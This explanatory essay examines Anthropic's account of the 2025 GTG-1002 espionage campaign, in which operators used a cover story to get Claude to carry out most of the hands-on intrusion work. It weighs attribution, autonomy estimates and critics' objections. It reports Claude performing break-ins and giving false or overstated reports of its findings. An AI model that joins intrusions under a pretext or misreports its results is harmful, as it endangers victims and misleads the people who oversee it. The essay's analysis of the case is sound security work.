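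The humans spent only a few minutes supervising Claude for every hour or more of its work, but their supervision was important because the attack stopped at each approval point until someone answered, and some of Claude's reports were false. Klein told CyberScoop that this need for an operator was why Anthropic had described the attack as "not fully automatic or fully agentic". The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous". Three weeks later, Graham told the same committee that it was "largely autonomous". Compared with the committee's wording, Graham's gives more weight to how much Claude did between approvals and less to what the humans controlled.

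It is also hard to tell which approvals the attack needed and which the operators simply wanted. Someone had to catch the false reports, but a spy service would probably want to decide for itself which secrets to take, however reliable the AI was. Graham testified that the attack "fundamentally required" a human at various points, but nobody has described running the framework without its approval points, so how far Claude would have got alone is unknown.

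The campaign is weak evidence that AI replaced expertise. Claude did a lot of work that skilled people would otherwise have done, but skilled people built the framework and checked the results. The framework also compensated for one of the model's known weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists losing track of an operation's state among the reasons AI systems fail at long attacks, and keeping track of that state was one of the framework's main functions.

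Anthropic's post nevertheless concludes that less experienced groups "can now potentially" carry out attacks like this one. That is an extrapolation, because no inexperienced group took part. Graham's written testimony is more careful, concluding that the attack demonstrated what AI could do for "dedicated, sophisticated groups".

Better evidence on novices came later. Among the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, an attacker's technical skill was only weakly related to the other parts of the risk score, with a correlation of 0.28 (1 would be a perfect match). That suggests skill was no longer a good guide to how dangerous an attacker with AI could be. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Claude graded the attackers' skill from their prompts and use of tools, and a risk score doesn't measure successful break-ins. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that individuals,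 including a hacktivist using stolen access keys, had sustained campaigns against several victims that would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier. In those cases, too, humans chose the targets and reviewed the data that came out.

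## Who was behind the attack?

Anthropic attributes the September 2025 campaign to GTG-1002, which it describes as a Chinese state-sponsored group. The evidence it has described makes it fairly likely that the operators were in China, but is much less informative about whether the Chinese state paid or directed them. As of December 2026, no government, security company or victim appears to have publicly confirmed the attribution using its own evidence.

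### The finding and its wording

Anthropic's blog post attributes the operation "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The full report states the same attribution without a confidence level or reasons. A month later, Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security under oath that the group was "sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party". By September 2026, Anthropic was calling the operation a "suspected state-sponsored campaign".

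In threat intelligence, a confidence level describes how good analysts think their evidence is. High confidence is not certainty, and companies define their levels differently. Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution* describes Google's scale for linking new activity to a known group. Google calls a link "confirmed" if it has full confidence in it, "suspected" if its confidence is high or moderate, and "possible" if its confidence is low. On that scale, "suspected" and "high confidence" can describe the same judgment, so Anthropic's later wording doesn't necessarily mean the company had become less confident. Anthropic's November 2025 report doesn't define its own scale.

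Analysts can also be sure which country was behind an attack without knowing which group carried it out. SentinelOne's *Follow the Smoke* attributes intrusions at more than 70 organizations to China-linked attackers with high confidence, but only "loosely" associates some of them with named groups. Anthropic went further by naming the state as sponsor, but it hasn't publicly matched GTG-1002 to any group that other companies track.

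"State-sponsored" could refer to intelligence officers or to a private company working under contract. *Tall Tales*, by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, which investigates digital surveillance, describes a Chinese shift toward state-sponsored attacks by private contractors. Some hackers both work for the state and steal for profit. Anthropic's report doesn't specify which arrangement it means.

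### What an AI company can see

Anthropic investigated from the attackers' side, using its records of the accounts, the instructions the operators gave Claude, when they gave them, and what Claude's tools sent back. Security companies usually work from the victim's side, using malware and logs left on the network.

Such records can reveal a lot about a person. In September 2026, Anthropic described a group of Chinese-speaking hackers it calls GTG-10007. It placed them in the city of Changsha and identified two as undergraduates. It also knew that one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company, which it probably couldn't have learned from a victim's server. By comparison, the November 2025 report contains almost nothing about the people behind GTG-1002 and doesn't give the language they wrote in.

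Anthropic saw only the parts of the victims' networks that Claude accessed. Its records also wouldn't normally show who sponsored the operators, meaning who paid them or gave them their list of targets, so Anthropic must have inferred this or learned it from someone else.

### Klein's evidence

Klein gave reporters some of the reasons that the report leaves out. The group's infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of known Chinese groups. Its targets matched the interests of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The operators kept Chinese office hours, took weekends off and paused for a Chinese holiday. Anthropic withheld some evidence, which is common practice because publishing it could teach attackers which mistakes gave them away. As a result, outsiders can judge the case only on the public evidence.

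The overlap in infrastructure could be the strongest evidence. It would be unlikely to be a coincidence if the operators connected through a server that investigators had already tied to Chinese spies, but it would mean very little if they used a commercial service with thousands of customers. Anthropic published no addresses, so outsiders can't tell which it was.

Even a good match would point to a country more than to a particular group. Sophos (2024), another security company, studied three clusters of attackers that had the same target and, in its view, worked under a central state authority. The malware and methods of a single cluster overlapped with those of four separately reported Chinese groups. Sophos said Chinese attackers are well known to share infrastructure and tools. An outsider could imitate such an overlap, but would first have to learn which servers the Chinese groups used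 and get access to them.

The group's behavior is weaker evidence of who it was, because its tools and techniques were ordinary. Klein may have meant other habits, such as how the operators managed their accounts, which would be stronger evidence.

How strongly the targets point to China depends on exactly who they were. Almost any large intelligence service would be interested in technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A list of ministries in countries that have disputes with Beijing would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not named the targets. A choice of targets is hard to fake, because an impostor would have to spend much of the operation attacking organizations it didn't care about. But people can share a state's interests without working for it. GTG-10007 also probed foreign governments, and Anthropic says the group's automated collection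 of public documents was "aligned with state intelligence priorities". Yet Anthropic described the group's members as Chinese-speaking operators, two of them students, and did not call the group state-sponsored.

Anthropic could easily observe the attackers' working hours, because Claude stopped at approval points until a person answered. Those hours alone only indicate a time zone, which China shares with Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia, among others. Weekends off suggest a salaried job, but they don't show whether the employer is a government or a contractor. Someone in Berlin could fake a nine-to-six Beijing day in September by starting at three in the morning, but this would be tiresome to keep up for weeks unless they used software to delay the messages.

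The holiday narrows the location further, but its timing is slightly odd. In 2025, China had no national public holiday between the Dragon Boat Festival, which ended on 2 June, and National Day on 1 October. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and described a ten-day investigation. Either the operators had been at work since the spring, some of their activity continued into October, or Klein meant a lesser occasion. If they had been at work since the spring, the campaign would have lasted much longer than its usual September label suggests.

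Together, these items make a reasonable case that the attackers were Chinese, because an impostor would have had to get all of them right. They are weaker evidence of state sponsorship, because a criminal gang in Shanghai could also keep office hours, observe the holiday and rent the same servers. The case for state sponsorship therefore depends mainly on the unnamed targets and on whatever evidence Anthropic has withheld.

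### China's denial

On 14 November, the day after the disclosure, Lin Jian of China's Foreign Ministry said he was unfamiliar with the report, but criticized "accusations made without evidence" and said that China opposed hacking. His statement appears in *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted by The Star. In Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese Embassy, called the attribution "unfounded speculation" and accused the United States of using cybersecurity to "smear and slander China".

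The denials are weak evidence, because Beijing has repeatedly rejected such accusations and would presumably have rejected this one whether or not it was true. Lin did have a point about the report, since it named a culprit without explaining how Anthropic had identified it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, raised the same question in comments to Fox Business, though he praised Anthropic's openness.

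### Has anyone confirmed it?

Members of the US Congress have repeated the attribution, but they cited Anthropic as their source. In November 2025, the leaders of the House Committee on Homeland Security invited the company to testify. They wrote that "Anthropic assessed with high confidence" that China backed the attackers, and offered no finding of their own. At the hearing, Representative Bennie Thompson cited "Anthropic's recent report". Fox Business reported in November that independent agencies had not confirmed the attribution, and no public confirmation seems to have followed.

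Reference works have added no independent support for the attribution. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, the campaign's entry in MITRE ATT&CK, draws on Anthropic's report but is more cautious, attributing the campaign to a "likely China nexus espionage actor". "Nexus" means a link to the country and leaves open who was in charge. Malpedia's *GTG-1002*, an entry in a catalogue of malware and hacking groups run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, lists no other name for the group and no malware linked to it. Security companies usually have their own names for groups they recognize, so the lack of another name is more significant than the lack of malware, which is unsurprising for a group that used mostly open-source tools.

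This silence isn't evidence that Anthropic was wrong. Anthropic notified authorities and industry partners, and some of them may privately agree with its conclusion. Governments can take years to publicly blame another state, and some never do. A security company without access to Anthropic's records would have had little to compare with its own.

Anthropic's September 2026 account of a Russian espionage group is much easier to compare with other evidence. Anthropic wrote that its attribution was consistent with public reporting linking the group, which it calls GTG-20006, to Midnight Blizzard. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that Western intelligence agencies have attributed Midnight Blizzard to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Microsoft had described one of the group's methods two months before Anthropic's report,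 and Anthropic added technical indicators.

### Why would Chinese spies use Claude?

The AI researcher Tiffany Saade was puzzled that a state with capable hackers and its own AI companies would use an American model whose maker watches for misuse, when it could run a model privately. Saade's explanation was that the attackers wanted to be seen. That could make sense, since a government may want its rivals to know what it can do even while it officially denies responsibility.

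But the operators tried hard to hide, using many accounts, disguised traffic and a cover story. Getting caught would also have been an unreliable way to send a message, since Anthropic had to notice the attack, identify the country correctly and decide to publish. Saade could still be right if the group wanted to be caught only after it had the data, but almost any behavior would fit that version of the theory.

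A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the work. Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, argued the day after the disclosure that the hackers' choice of Claude over a Chinese model such as DeepSeek showed the American lead in AI. Later cases support this explanation. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reports that Claude coded 16 tools for suppressing air defenses, aimed at Taiwan. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to send Claude nearly 3 million exchanges a day at their peak, to train Alibaba's own models. Anthropic found these cases after it had exposed GTG-1002, so the users had even more reason to expect scrutiny.

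One of CyberScoop's examples doesn't support the argument, though, because the user may have believed a Chinese model was answering. The user, who probably belonged to the Chinese military, reached Claude because a Chinese AI company had secretly forwarded its customers' requests.

The operators may also not have cared much about discovery. When investigators expose a spy group's custom malware, years of work can become useless. GTG-1002 relied mostly on free tools. It stood to lose some accounts and perhaps the servers behind them, but could presumably adapt its attack framework to another model. In August 2025, according to The Star, Anthropic said that Chinese hackers had used its AI against telecommunications providers and government databases in Vietnam. If the GTG-1002 operators read that news, they knew that Anthropic detected and publicized such attacks, and they either continued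 or started anyway.

Claude's quality and the minor consequences of getting caught are enough to explain why the attackers chose it. They also remove a reason Saade's puzzle gives for doubting that Chinese state hackers were responsible, since such hackers no longer seem likely to avoid Claude.

### Why behavior is becoming weaker evidence

Investigators have long recognized hacking groups partly by their habits, such as which tools they use and in what order. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested whether AI agents could copy those habits. (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled and usually state-backed hacking group.) They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.6 instructions based on MITRE ATT&CK's profiles of three Russian groups, one North Korean group and one Chinese group. The agents attacked two simulated networks in 20 experiments of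 about six hours each, while an AI defender tried to stop them.

The agents seriously compromised one network all ten times. Between 55 and 80 percent of the techniques they used there appeared in the profile of the group they were imitating. For APT41, the Chinese group, 27 of the 42 techniques matched, or 64 percent. On the other network, whose parts were better separated, the agents rarely got past the opening steps, which were the same whichever group they were imitating.

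Balassone and colleagues conclude that an attacker from any country could plausibly pass for one of these groups. That goes somewhat beyond their results. Many groups use the same common techniques, so an agent imitating Russians might match the Chinese profile fairly well too. The agents also didn't build custom malware or try to remove their traces, two behaviors that help analysts tell groups apart. The researchers compared the attacks with written profiles, not with working analysts' judgments, and every attack in the main experiments used the same model and agent software.

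The finding that agents behave alike is more convincing, and it matters more for GTG-1002. If Claude chooses what to try next, the traces on a victim's network partly reflect how Claude tends to act. Another country's hackers could leave similar traces by using the same model and open-source tools. The overlap in behavior that Klein described is therefore good evidence of who was responsible only to the extent that it concerns what the humans did.

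An attacker's skill has also become a somewhat weaker clue to who they are. In its November 2025 report, Anthropic called GTG-1002 "well-resourced" and "professionally coordinated", qualities that investigators traditionally associated with states. Ten months later, Anthropic wrote that sophistication had "stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". By then, GTG-10007 had targeted roughly fifty organizations, using agents that worked in parallel and saved their progress between sessions. Inferring from skill that a state was responsible was somewhat safer in September 2025, when fewer people had built such systems.

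This makes an AI company's records of the humans more valuable, but attackers can make those records misleading too. The hacktivist in Anthropic's September 2026 report worked for a month using only stolen access keys, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' legitimate owners. According to Graham, GTG-1002's operators created their own accounts, so Anthropic may have been able to see more about them than it could about a similar group using stolen keys.

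## Why did security researchers doubt the report, and how far are they answered?

Security researchers doubted Anthropic's report mainly because it contained almost nothing they could check. That complaint is still valid for the September 2025 campaign. Anthropic has a good answer to the objection that the attackers' tools were ordinary. The objection that AI models couldn't do this kind of work was weaker than it seemed, even in 2025. The accusation that the report was marketing is a reason to read it carefully, but the best evidence of exaggeration is Anthropic's own wording.

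### The missing indicators

Security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained about the "complete lack" of indicators of compromise. He wrote on Mastodon that existing alarms would probably catch the open-source tools GTG-1002 had used, and he suspected that Anthropic had left the indicators out to avoid being "called out over that". His posts appear in Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*, a copy of a BleepingComputer article. BleepingComputer had asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer. In BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*, Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender similarly called Anthropic's claims "bold, speculative" and unsupported by verifiable evidence.

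The most detailed version of this criticism came from an offensive security specialist who writes as djnn and was quoted by the technology news site The Stack. Djnn argued that a threat report should help other organizations find the same attack on their own networks. Such a report would normally list internet domains, file fingerprints, the attackers' addresses and tools, and the matching techniques in MITRE ATT&CK. Djnn found none of this in Anthropic's report and wrote that it "smells like bullshit". Anthropic described the kinds of tools the group had used but named no specific tools or addresses.

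Jacob Klein of Anthropic replied that the company had shared indicators privately with partners, which fits the report's statement that it had notified industry partners. A security company that received the attackers' addresses could have blocked them for all its customers without publishing them, so private sharing may have protected many people.

Sharing the indicators privately with partners did not help outsiders check Anthropic's account. No partner appears to have said publicly what it received or whether it found a match. Organizations that were neither partners nor on Anthropic's list of victims could not search their own logs for the indicators. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding them, such as protecting victims or an ongoing investigation, but the report doesn't give any.

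Even a full list would have settled only part of the argument. A company that found one of the addresses in its logs would have had good evidence that the attack took place, and other investigators could have compared the address with their records of Chinese groups. But an address can't show whether Claude or a person chose each step of the attack. File fingerprints would have been of little use, because the attackers used free tools that legitimate testers also run. To check the claim that Claude did most of the work, an outsider would need to see Anthropic's records, perhaps as edited transcripts or through an independent reviewer.

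A month before Anthropic's report, according to The Stack, the security company Volexity published indicators for a group it calls UTA0388, which it believed was using language models. Volexity had evidence from the attacks but couldn't see the group's conversations with a model, so it had to infer the use of AI from signs such as nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of the group's campaigns. Anthropic could see its attackers' conversations with Claude, but published neither those nor traces of the attacks.

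### Ordinary tools

Beaumont also wrote that the report's operational impact for defenders "should likely be zero". Companies detect intruders largely by their activity on the network, so an alarm for a common scanning tool will go off whether a person or Claude is running it.

Anthropic agreed that the tools were ordinary. It wrote that the group's development work had focused on "integration rather than novel capabilities", and argued that the attack was new in its scale and in how much of the orchestration the AI handled. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, also called the attacks themselves "trivial" but worried that the AI had largely orchestrated them itself. He compared the campaign to a "hello world" program, the simple first exercise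 that shows a programming language works.

Beaumont's conclusion holds for an organization whose alarms work and whose staff respond quickly. In Anthropic's example, Claude finds and exploits a weakness in one to four hours, so staff who read an alert the next morning may be too late. An alarm for hacking tools may also miss an intruder who logs in with an employee's real password. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the victims had noticed the intrusion before the company contacted them.

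Daniel Card, another security researcher, argued for worrying less about AI, pointing out that most organizations can't get people to choose decent passwords or patch the servers they know about, and that attackers already get in with simple scripts. But if so many networks are open to simple attacks, a system that can try them on thirty organizations at once is a real problem.

Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, raised an objection that is harder to answer. She told Live Science that the campaign looked like advanced automation under human direction, and that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve "similar efficiencies". If she is right, even the orchestration wasn't much of an advance.

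She is probably right about scanning. Her argument is less convincing for lateral movement, because a script can only handle situations its author expected. Anthropic published no comparison with a scripted attack on the same targets, though, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the AI added.

### Could the models really do this?

Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, didn't believe that attackers could get AI models to do things nobody else could. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* repeats his question from the news site Ars Technica about why the models would give attackers 90 percent of what they wanted when everyone else had to put up with flattery, refusals and hallucinations.

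Part of the answer is that Claude hallucinated for the attackers too, and most of their attacks failed. Tentler also seems to treat Anthropic's percentage as a measure of success, when it was an estimate of Claude's share of the work, which can be 90 percent even in an attack that fails.

His argument also assumes that the attackers used Claude in much the same way as other people do. But they had their attack framework and a cover story, and a researcher who openly asks a model for help with an attack will get more refusals than they did.

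The number of attempts also matters. Suppose an attack has a one-in-eight chance of success, which is close to the actual rate if four of about thirty targets were breached. A researcher who tries it on four networks has a 59 percent chance of failing every time, and may reasonably conclude that the method doesn't work. A group that tries it on thirty networks can expect about four break-ins. Real targets vary in difficulty, but the example shows how both could report their experience honestly.

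Some evidence in late 2025 supported Tentler's doubts. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, says independent researchers had found that agents could not yet perform multi-step tasks without human input and didn't automate attacks much better than older tools. These findings are a good reason to doubt an estimate of 80 to 90 percent, but a weaker reason to doubt the campaign itself, because Anthropic's account included human input at every major step.

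The BBC mentions another reason for doubt. A Google paper from the same month examined hackers' attempts to create new kinds of malicious software with AI and concluded that these tools were still in testing and not very successful. GTG-1002 relied on existing tools, so the finding has little bearing on what the group could do.

There was also evidence against Tentler. Packages that let AI agents operate security tools were already available, and heise online describes one with more than 150 tools, although it still needed a lot of human expertise. Even The Stack, which was scathing about the report, thought it "hardly inconceivable" that attackers would use such packages. Anthropic had also found in its own evaluations that AI's cyber capabilities had doubled in six months. If so, a researcher who had tried agents in the spring was basing their judgment on noticeably weaker technology.

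Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University told Live Science that many parts of the story were plausible but likely overstated, which was probably the best conclusion at the time. The details he found believable included the need to correct Claude's invented findings and the small number of successful break-ins. Anthropic had little reason to make these up, since neither makes Claude look good.

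Some skeptics overstated their case. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, Anthropic had pointed out that Claude "may well have hallucinated" the information it supposedly stole. Anthropic actually wrote that Claude had fabricated some results and that the company's investigators had validated a handful of the break-ins.

Tentler's objection has since become harder to maintain. In September 2026, Anthropic described an attack in which AI agents did "nearly all of the work" of stealing access tokens from more than 40 companies. Nobody can now dismiss the 2025 account just because it sounds impossible, but the later attack doesn't prove what Claude did a year earlier, because the models had improved in the meantime.

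### The charge of marketing

Card called the report "marketing guff". After the US senator Chris Murphy responded to the report by calling for tougher regulation of AI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun believed that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to push for rules that would disadvantage open models, which anyone can download and run.

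Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported on 14 October that David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, had accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Sacks made the accusation a month before Anthropic disclosed the campaign, so it can't count as evidence about the campaign.

Anthropic did have a motive to exaggerate. Saying that Claude did the work of a team of hackers makes Claude look capable. Anthropic also ended its post by advising security teams to try AI for defense, and it sells AI they could use. There is less evidence in the text for the regulatory motive. Anthropic called for better safeguards and more sharing of information about threats, but it didn't ask for a new law in either the post or the report. LeCun also had an interest, since he worked for a company that released open models.

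A motive can't show whether a particular claim is false, but a few examples support the skeptics. Anthropic's post originally overstated the speed of the attack, applied the 80 to 90 percent figure to the whole campaign, and left out the full report's statement that Claude "frequently overstated findings". All three differences made Claude look more capable. The full report also has some inflated language, such as the claim that Claude worked at "physically impossible request rates", which presumably meant rates impossible for a person.

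The Stack reports that in 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, claimed in a post that the company's Opus model could find complex security flaws with "trivial prompting". The security researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the flaw in Clinton's example and the fix for it. Clinton said he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience.

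These examples justify some suspicion of Anthropic's summaries, especially where they describe how fast or independent Claude was. The examples don't suggest that Anthropic invented the campaign. It corrected its claim about Claude's speed within a day, and it volunteered that Claude had been unreliable and that most of the targets had escaped. It also made the embarrassing admission that spies had used its product to get into government agencies.

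### What defenders could have learned

Jen Easterly, the former US cybersecurity official, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but complained that it had written too little about Claude's failures, the operators' prompts and the moments when humans stepped in. This is probably the most useful criticism, because it would still apply if everything in the report were true.

Anthropic described Claude's false claims in general terms, but gave no rate and didn't explain why the failed attacks had failed. An explanation could have helped defenders. If Claude tended to trust any password it found, companies could plant fake ones and set an alarm for when somebody tried them. It would also help to know if Claude got stuck on a certain kind of login page. It's hard to see how a simple count of false claims would have helped an attacker, and publishing one would have made the charge of marketing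 less convincing.

Anthropic had a better reason to withhold the prompts, since the exact wording that persuaded Claude to take part could have helped other attackers. But it could have published how often Claude refused, or how long the cover story worked, without revealing the wording.

Anthropic has since said more about the humans' part. Klein and Logan Graham described the operators' reviews in interviews and testimony, and in June 2026 Guru and colleagues explained which decisions the humans had kept for themselves. These accounts answer much of what Easterly wanted to know about human intervention, but they don't show how many times an operator had to correct Claude.

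### Heeding the warning without the details

Some experts thought the warning was justified whether or not Anthropic had overstated its case. Toby Murray, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, argued in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that AI-enabled attacks were here to stay "whatever the details of this particular campaign". He allowed that someone might find current AI hacking "lame", but thought defenders would be foolish to assume it would stay that way. He considered the report a timely reminder to invest in security.

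That was good advice, and it has held up well. But organizations could have followed it without the report, so it doesn't make Anthropic's account any more likely to be true.

Live Science went further and concluded that the importance of the incident didn't depend on whether Claude had done 50 or 90 percent of the work. That may be true for a company deciding whether to improve its defenses, but the percentage matters a great deal for estimating how many attacks to expect. If human labor is what limits the number of attacks, the same staff can attack twice as many targets when AI does half of the work, five times as many when it does 80 percent, and ten times as many when it does 90 percent. Ajao's concern about lower barriers to espionage would apply in each case.

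People who accepted the report sometimes got its details wrong too. Lee, of the SANS Institute, described the campaign as "something that actually happened" but said it had about 30 "US targets", although Anthropic had described the targets as global. At the December 2025 hearing of the House Committee on Homeland Security, Representative Josh Brecheen said the attack showed that complex campaigns could run with "little to no human interaction", but the operators had made several critical decisions in each full attack.

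### What changed in September 2026

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 contains much of what critics found missing from the company's report ten months earlier. It includes indicators of compromise for several groups, among them the Russian spies it calls GTG-20006 and suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data for extortion. The ShinyHunters lists cover the addresses the attackers connected from, the places they sent stolen data, and the IDs of their Telegram groups. Anthropic also named malware, tools and some of the attackers' online aliases.

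Martin wrote that security experts had largely applauded the report, and compared its indicators and in-depth analysis favorably with similar reporting from OpenAI. In November 2025, The Stack had instead cited an OpenAI report as an example of what Anthropic should have done. Anthropic had the same commercial interests in both years, so the better evidence probably explains much of the better reception.

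Some gaps remain. Martin noted that Anthropic gave no overall figures for the misuse it detects. Anthropic describes the cases it reports as its most notable and novel, so readers can't use them to judge how common such attacks are. The report also appears to have no list of indicators for GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group whose methods most resemble GTG-1002's.

David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, worried about how the press would treat such reports. He pointed out that the public knew about these cases only because Anthropic had investigated them, and warned that companies would stop sharing if nobody encouraged or required them to. That is a fair reason to give a company credit for an incomplete report, but not a reason for outsiders to accept claims they can't check. Anthropic evidently published again despite the skepticism of 2025.

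The newer report adds very little about the 2025 case, because it covers activity that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onward and mentions the earlier campaign only as the origin of a method that had since spread. The June 2026 analysis by Guru and colleagues is more helpful. The table compares some of what djnn asked for with what Anthropic and others have published.

| What djnn asked for | In the November 2025 report | Published by December 2026 |
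|---|---|---|
| Addresses, domains and file fingerprints | None | None known |
| Techniques matched to MITRE ATT&CK | None | Yes, by Guru and colleagues and by MITRE |
| The attackers' tools | General categories | Slightly more detail from Guru and colleagues |
| The information taken | General categories | Tens of thousands of workflow records, plus documents on internal systems, which Claude prepared for exfiltration |
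| How to recognize an AI agent on a network | Nothing specific | Nothing specific to this case |

The MITRE ATT&CK entry can't replace the missing evidence, because MITRE based its list of techniques on Anthropic's report and had to interpret some vague passages. For example, MITRE classifies the operators' testing servers as infrastructure they had compromised, but Anthropic never wrote that the servers belonged to anyone else.

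Anthropic could still publish the indicators for GTG-1002, including the addresses the group used. An organization that has kept its old logs could then find out whether it was one of the roughly thirty targets, and security companies could check the addresses against their own records of Chinese hacking groups. Blocking the addresses would achieve little now, because the group has had more than a year to move to new servers.

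## Was it the first attack of its kind?

The September 2025 campaign was probably the first publicly reported spying operation in which an AI agent did most of the hands-on work against real organizations. Anthropic's broadest claim, that this was the first large attack with little human involvement, is false if it covers computer worms, which have spread without human direction for decades. In August 2025, Anthropic had also reported an extortion case that resembled the campaign more than the company later suggested.

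### What Anthropic claimed

In its blog post, Anthropic wrote that it believed the campaign was the "first documented case of a large-scale cyberattack executed without substantial human intervention". On X, it wrote "large-scale AI cyberattack", according to LexisNexis, a legal information service. Adding "AI" excludes worms and other older automation, which makes the X version much easier to defend.

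In its full report, Anthropic also called the campaign the first documented case of an AI agent "obtaining access to confirmed high-value targets for intelligence collection", such as large technology companies and government agencies.

The claims cover only documented attacks, so a later discovery can change the order. This has already happened with malware that uses language models. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced PromptLock as the first known AI-powered ransomware, which locks or steals files and demands payment (ESET, 2025). ESET learned two days later that it had found a university research prototype, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. ESET still counts PromptLock as the first.

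The following month, The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers had identified a program called MalTerminal, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write malicious code. It relied on a service that OpenAI deprecated in early November 2023, so it was probably written before then. The researchers found no sign that anyone had used it. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026) nevertheless describes a Russian-linked program from July 2025 as the first known malware with AI in its attack workflow. Which program counts as the first depends partly on whether prototypes are included.

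Anthropic never set a threshold for "large-scale". About thirty targets is a lot for one AI-run operation, but not for espionage in general, since SentinelOne has attributed intrusions at more than 70 organizations to China-linked attackers.

"Substantial" is the vaguest of the three words. The operators spent little time on each attack, but if they had never approved an exploitation, Claude would have tested many systems without breaking into any.

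### Four forerunners

Four earlier cases resemble the campaign in some way. Two involved real targets, and the other two were research.

| Case | Who directed the work | What the AI did | Real victims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42's simulation, May 2025 | Researchers, with "minimal input" | Took part in every stage, from break-in to exfiltration | No |
| Malware linked to APT28, July 2025 | The malware's authors, through fixed requests | Wrote commands for collecting system details and documents | Ukrainian government bodies received it |
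| GTG-2002, August 2025 | One criminal | Helped with break-ins, analyzed stolen data, wrote ransom notes | Yes, potentially 17 or more |
| New York University's prototype, August 2025 | Nobody after launch | Searched a computer, chose files and attacked them | No |
| September 2025 campaign | Operators, at approval points | Most of the hands-on work | Yes, perhaps four |

GTG-2002 is the closest match. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and then threatened to publish it. Security researchers call this "vibe hacking". The operation potentially affected at least 17 organizations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude read victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, which was occasionally more than $500,000.

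In November, Anthropic called the September 2025 campaign a significant escalation from GTG-2002, in which it said humans had "remained very much in the loop directing operations". In August, it had described GTG-2002 quite differently. It wrote then that Claude had made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including how to get into networks and which data to take, and that the file of standing instructions the criminal gave Claude was only a guide to preferences. Jacob Klein told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to the security news site OODA Loop. In the September 2025 campaign, an operator decided which data to take, so Claude seems to have had less freedom on that point than in the earlier case.

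Both accounts could be accurate, since a person can leave most of the choices to Claude and still have to ask for each piece of work. Anthropic's August report also describes Claude giving "real-time assistance" during live break-ins, which suggests the criminal was at the keyboard for much of the time. But Anthropic has published no percentage, timings or count of human decisions for GTG-2002, so outsiders can't measure the escalation between the two cases. Anthropic also described them in nearly the same words, reporting "unprecedented integration" of AI throughout the attack in August and "unprecedented integration and autonomy" in November.

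GTG-2002 also weakens the claim about high-value targets. Claude extracted data from a defense contractor, including documents under US arms export controls, which spies would value as much as an extortionist did. The remaining differences are the motive, since the GTG-2002 criminal wanted money, and, less clearly, how the attackers got in. Anthropic wrote in November that the GTG-2002 intrusions had begun with remote-access connections that were already compromised, while in the September 2025 campaign Claude found and exploited the flaws itself. But Anthropic had reported in August that Claude also scanned thousands of remote-access systems for GTG-2002 and identified vulnerable ones.

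The August report's case of Chinese hacking in Vietnam may be closer in purpose to the September attack, since the attacker targeted telecommunications providers and government databases, as spies typically do. Anthropic wrote that the attacker had used Claude for nearly all the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK. Anthropic's claim about high-value targets is still correct if the attacker broke in and Claude only gave advice or wrote code.

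The malware linked to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russia's special services, reached real government targets but used AI for very little. SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from Ukraine's communications security agency, describes emails that appeared to come from a ministry official and carried a program called LAMEHUG. The agency's experts linked the program to APT28 with moderate confidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which calls the program PROMPTSTEAL, reports that this was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in live operations.

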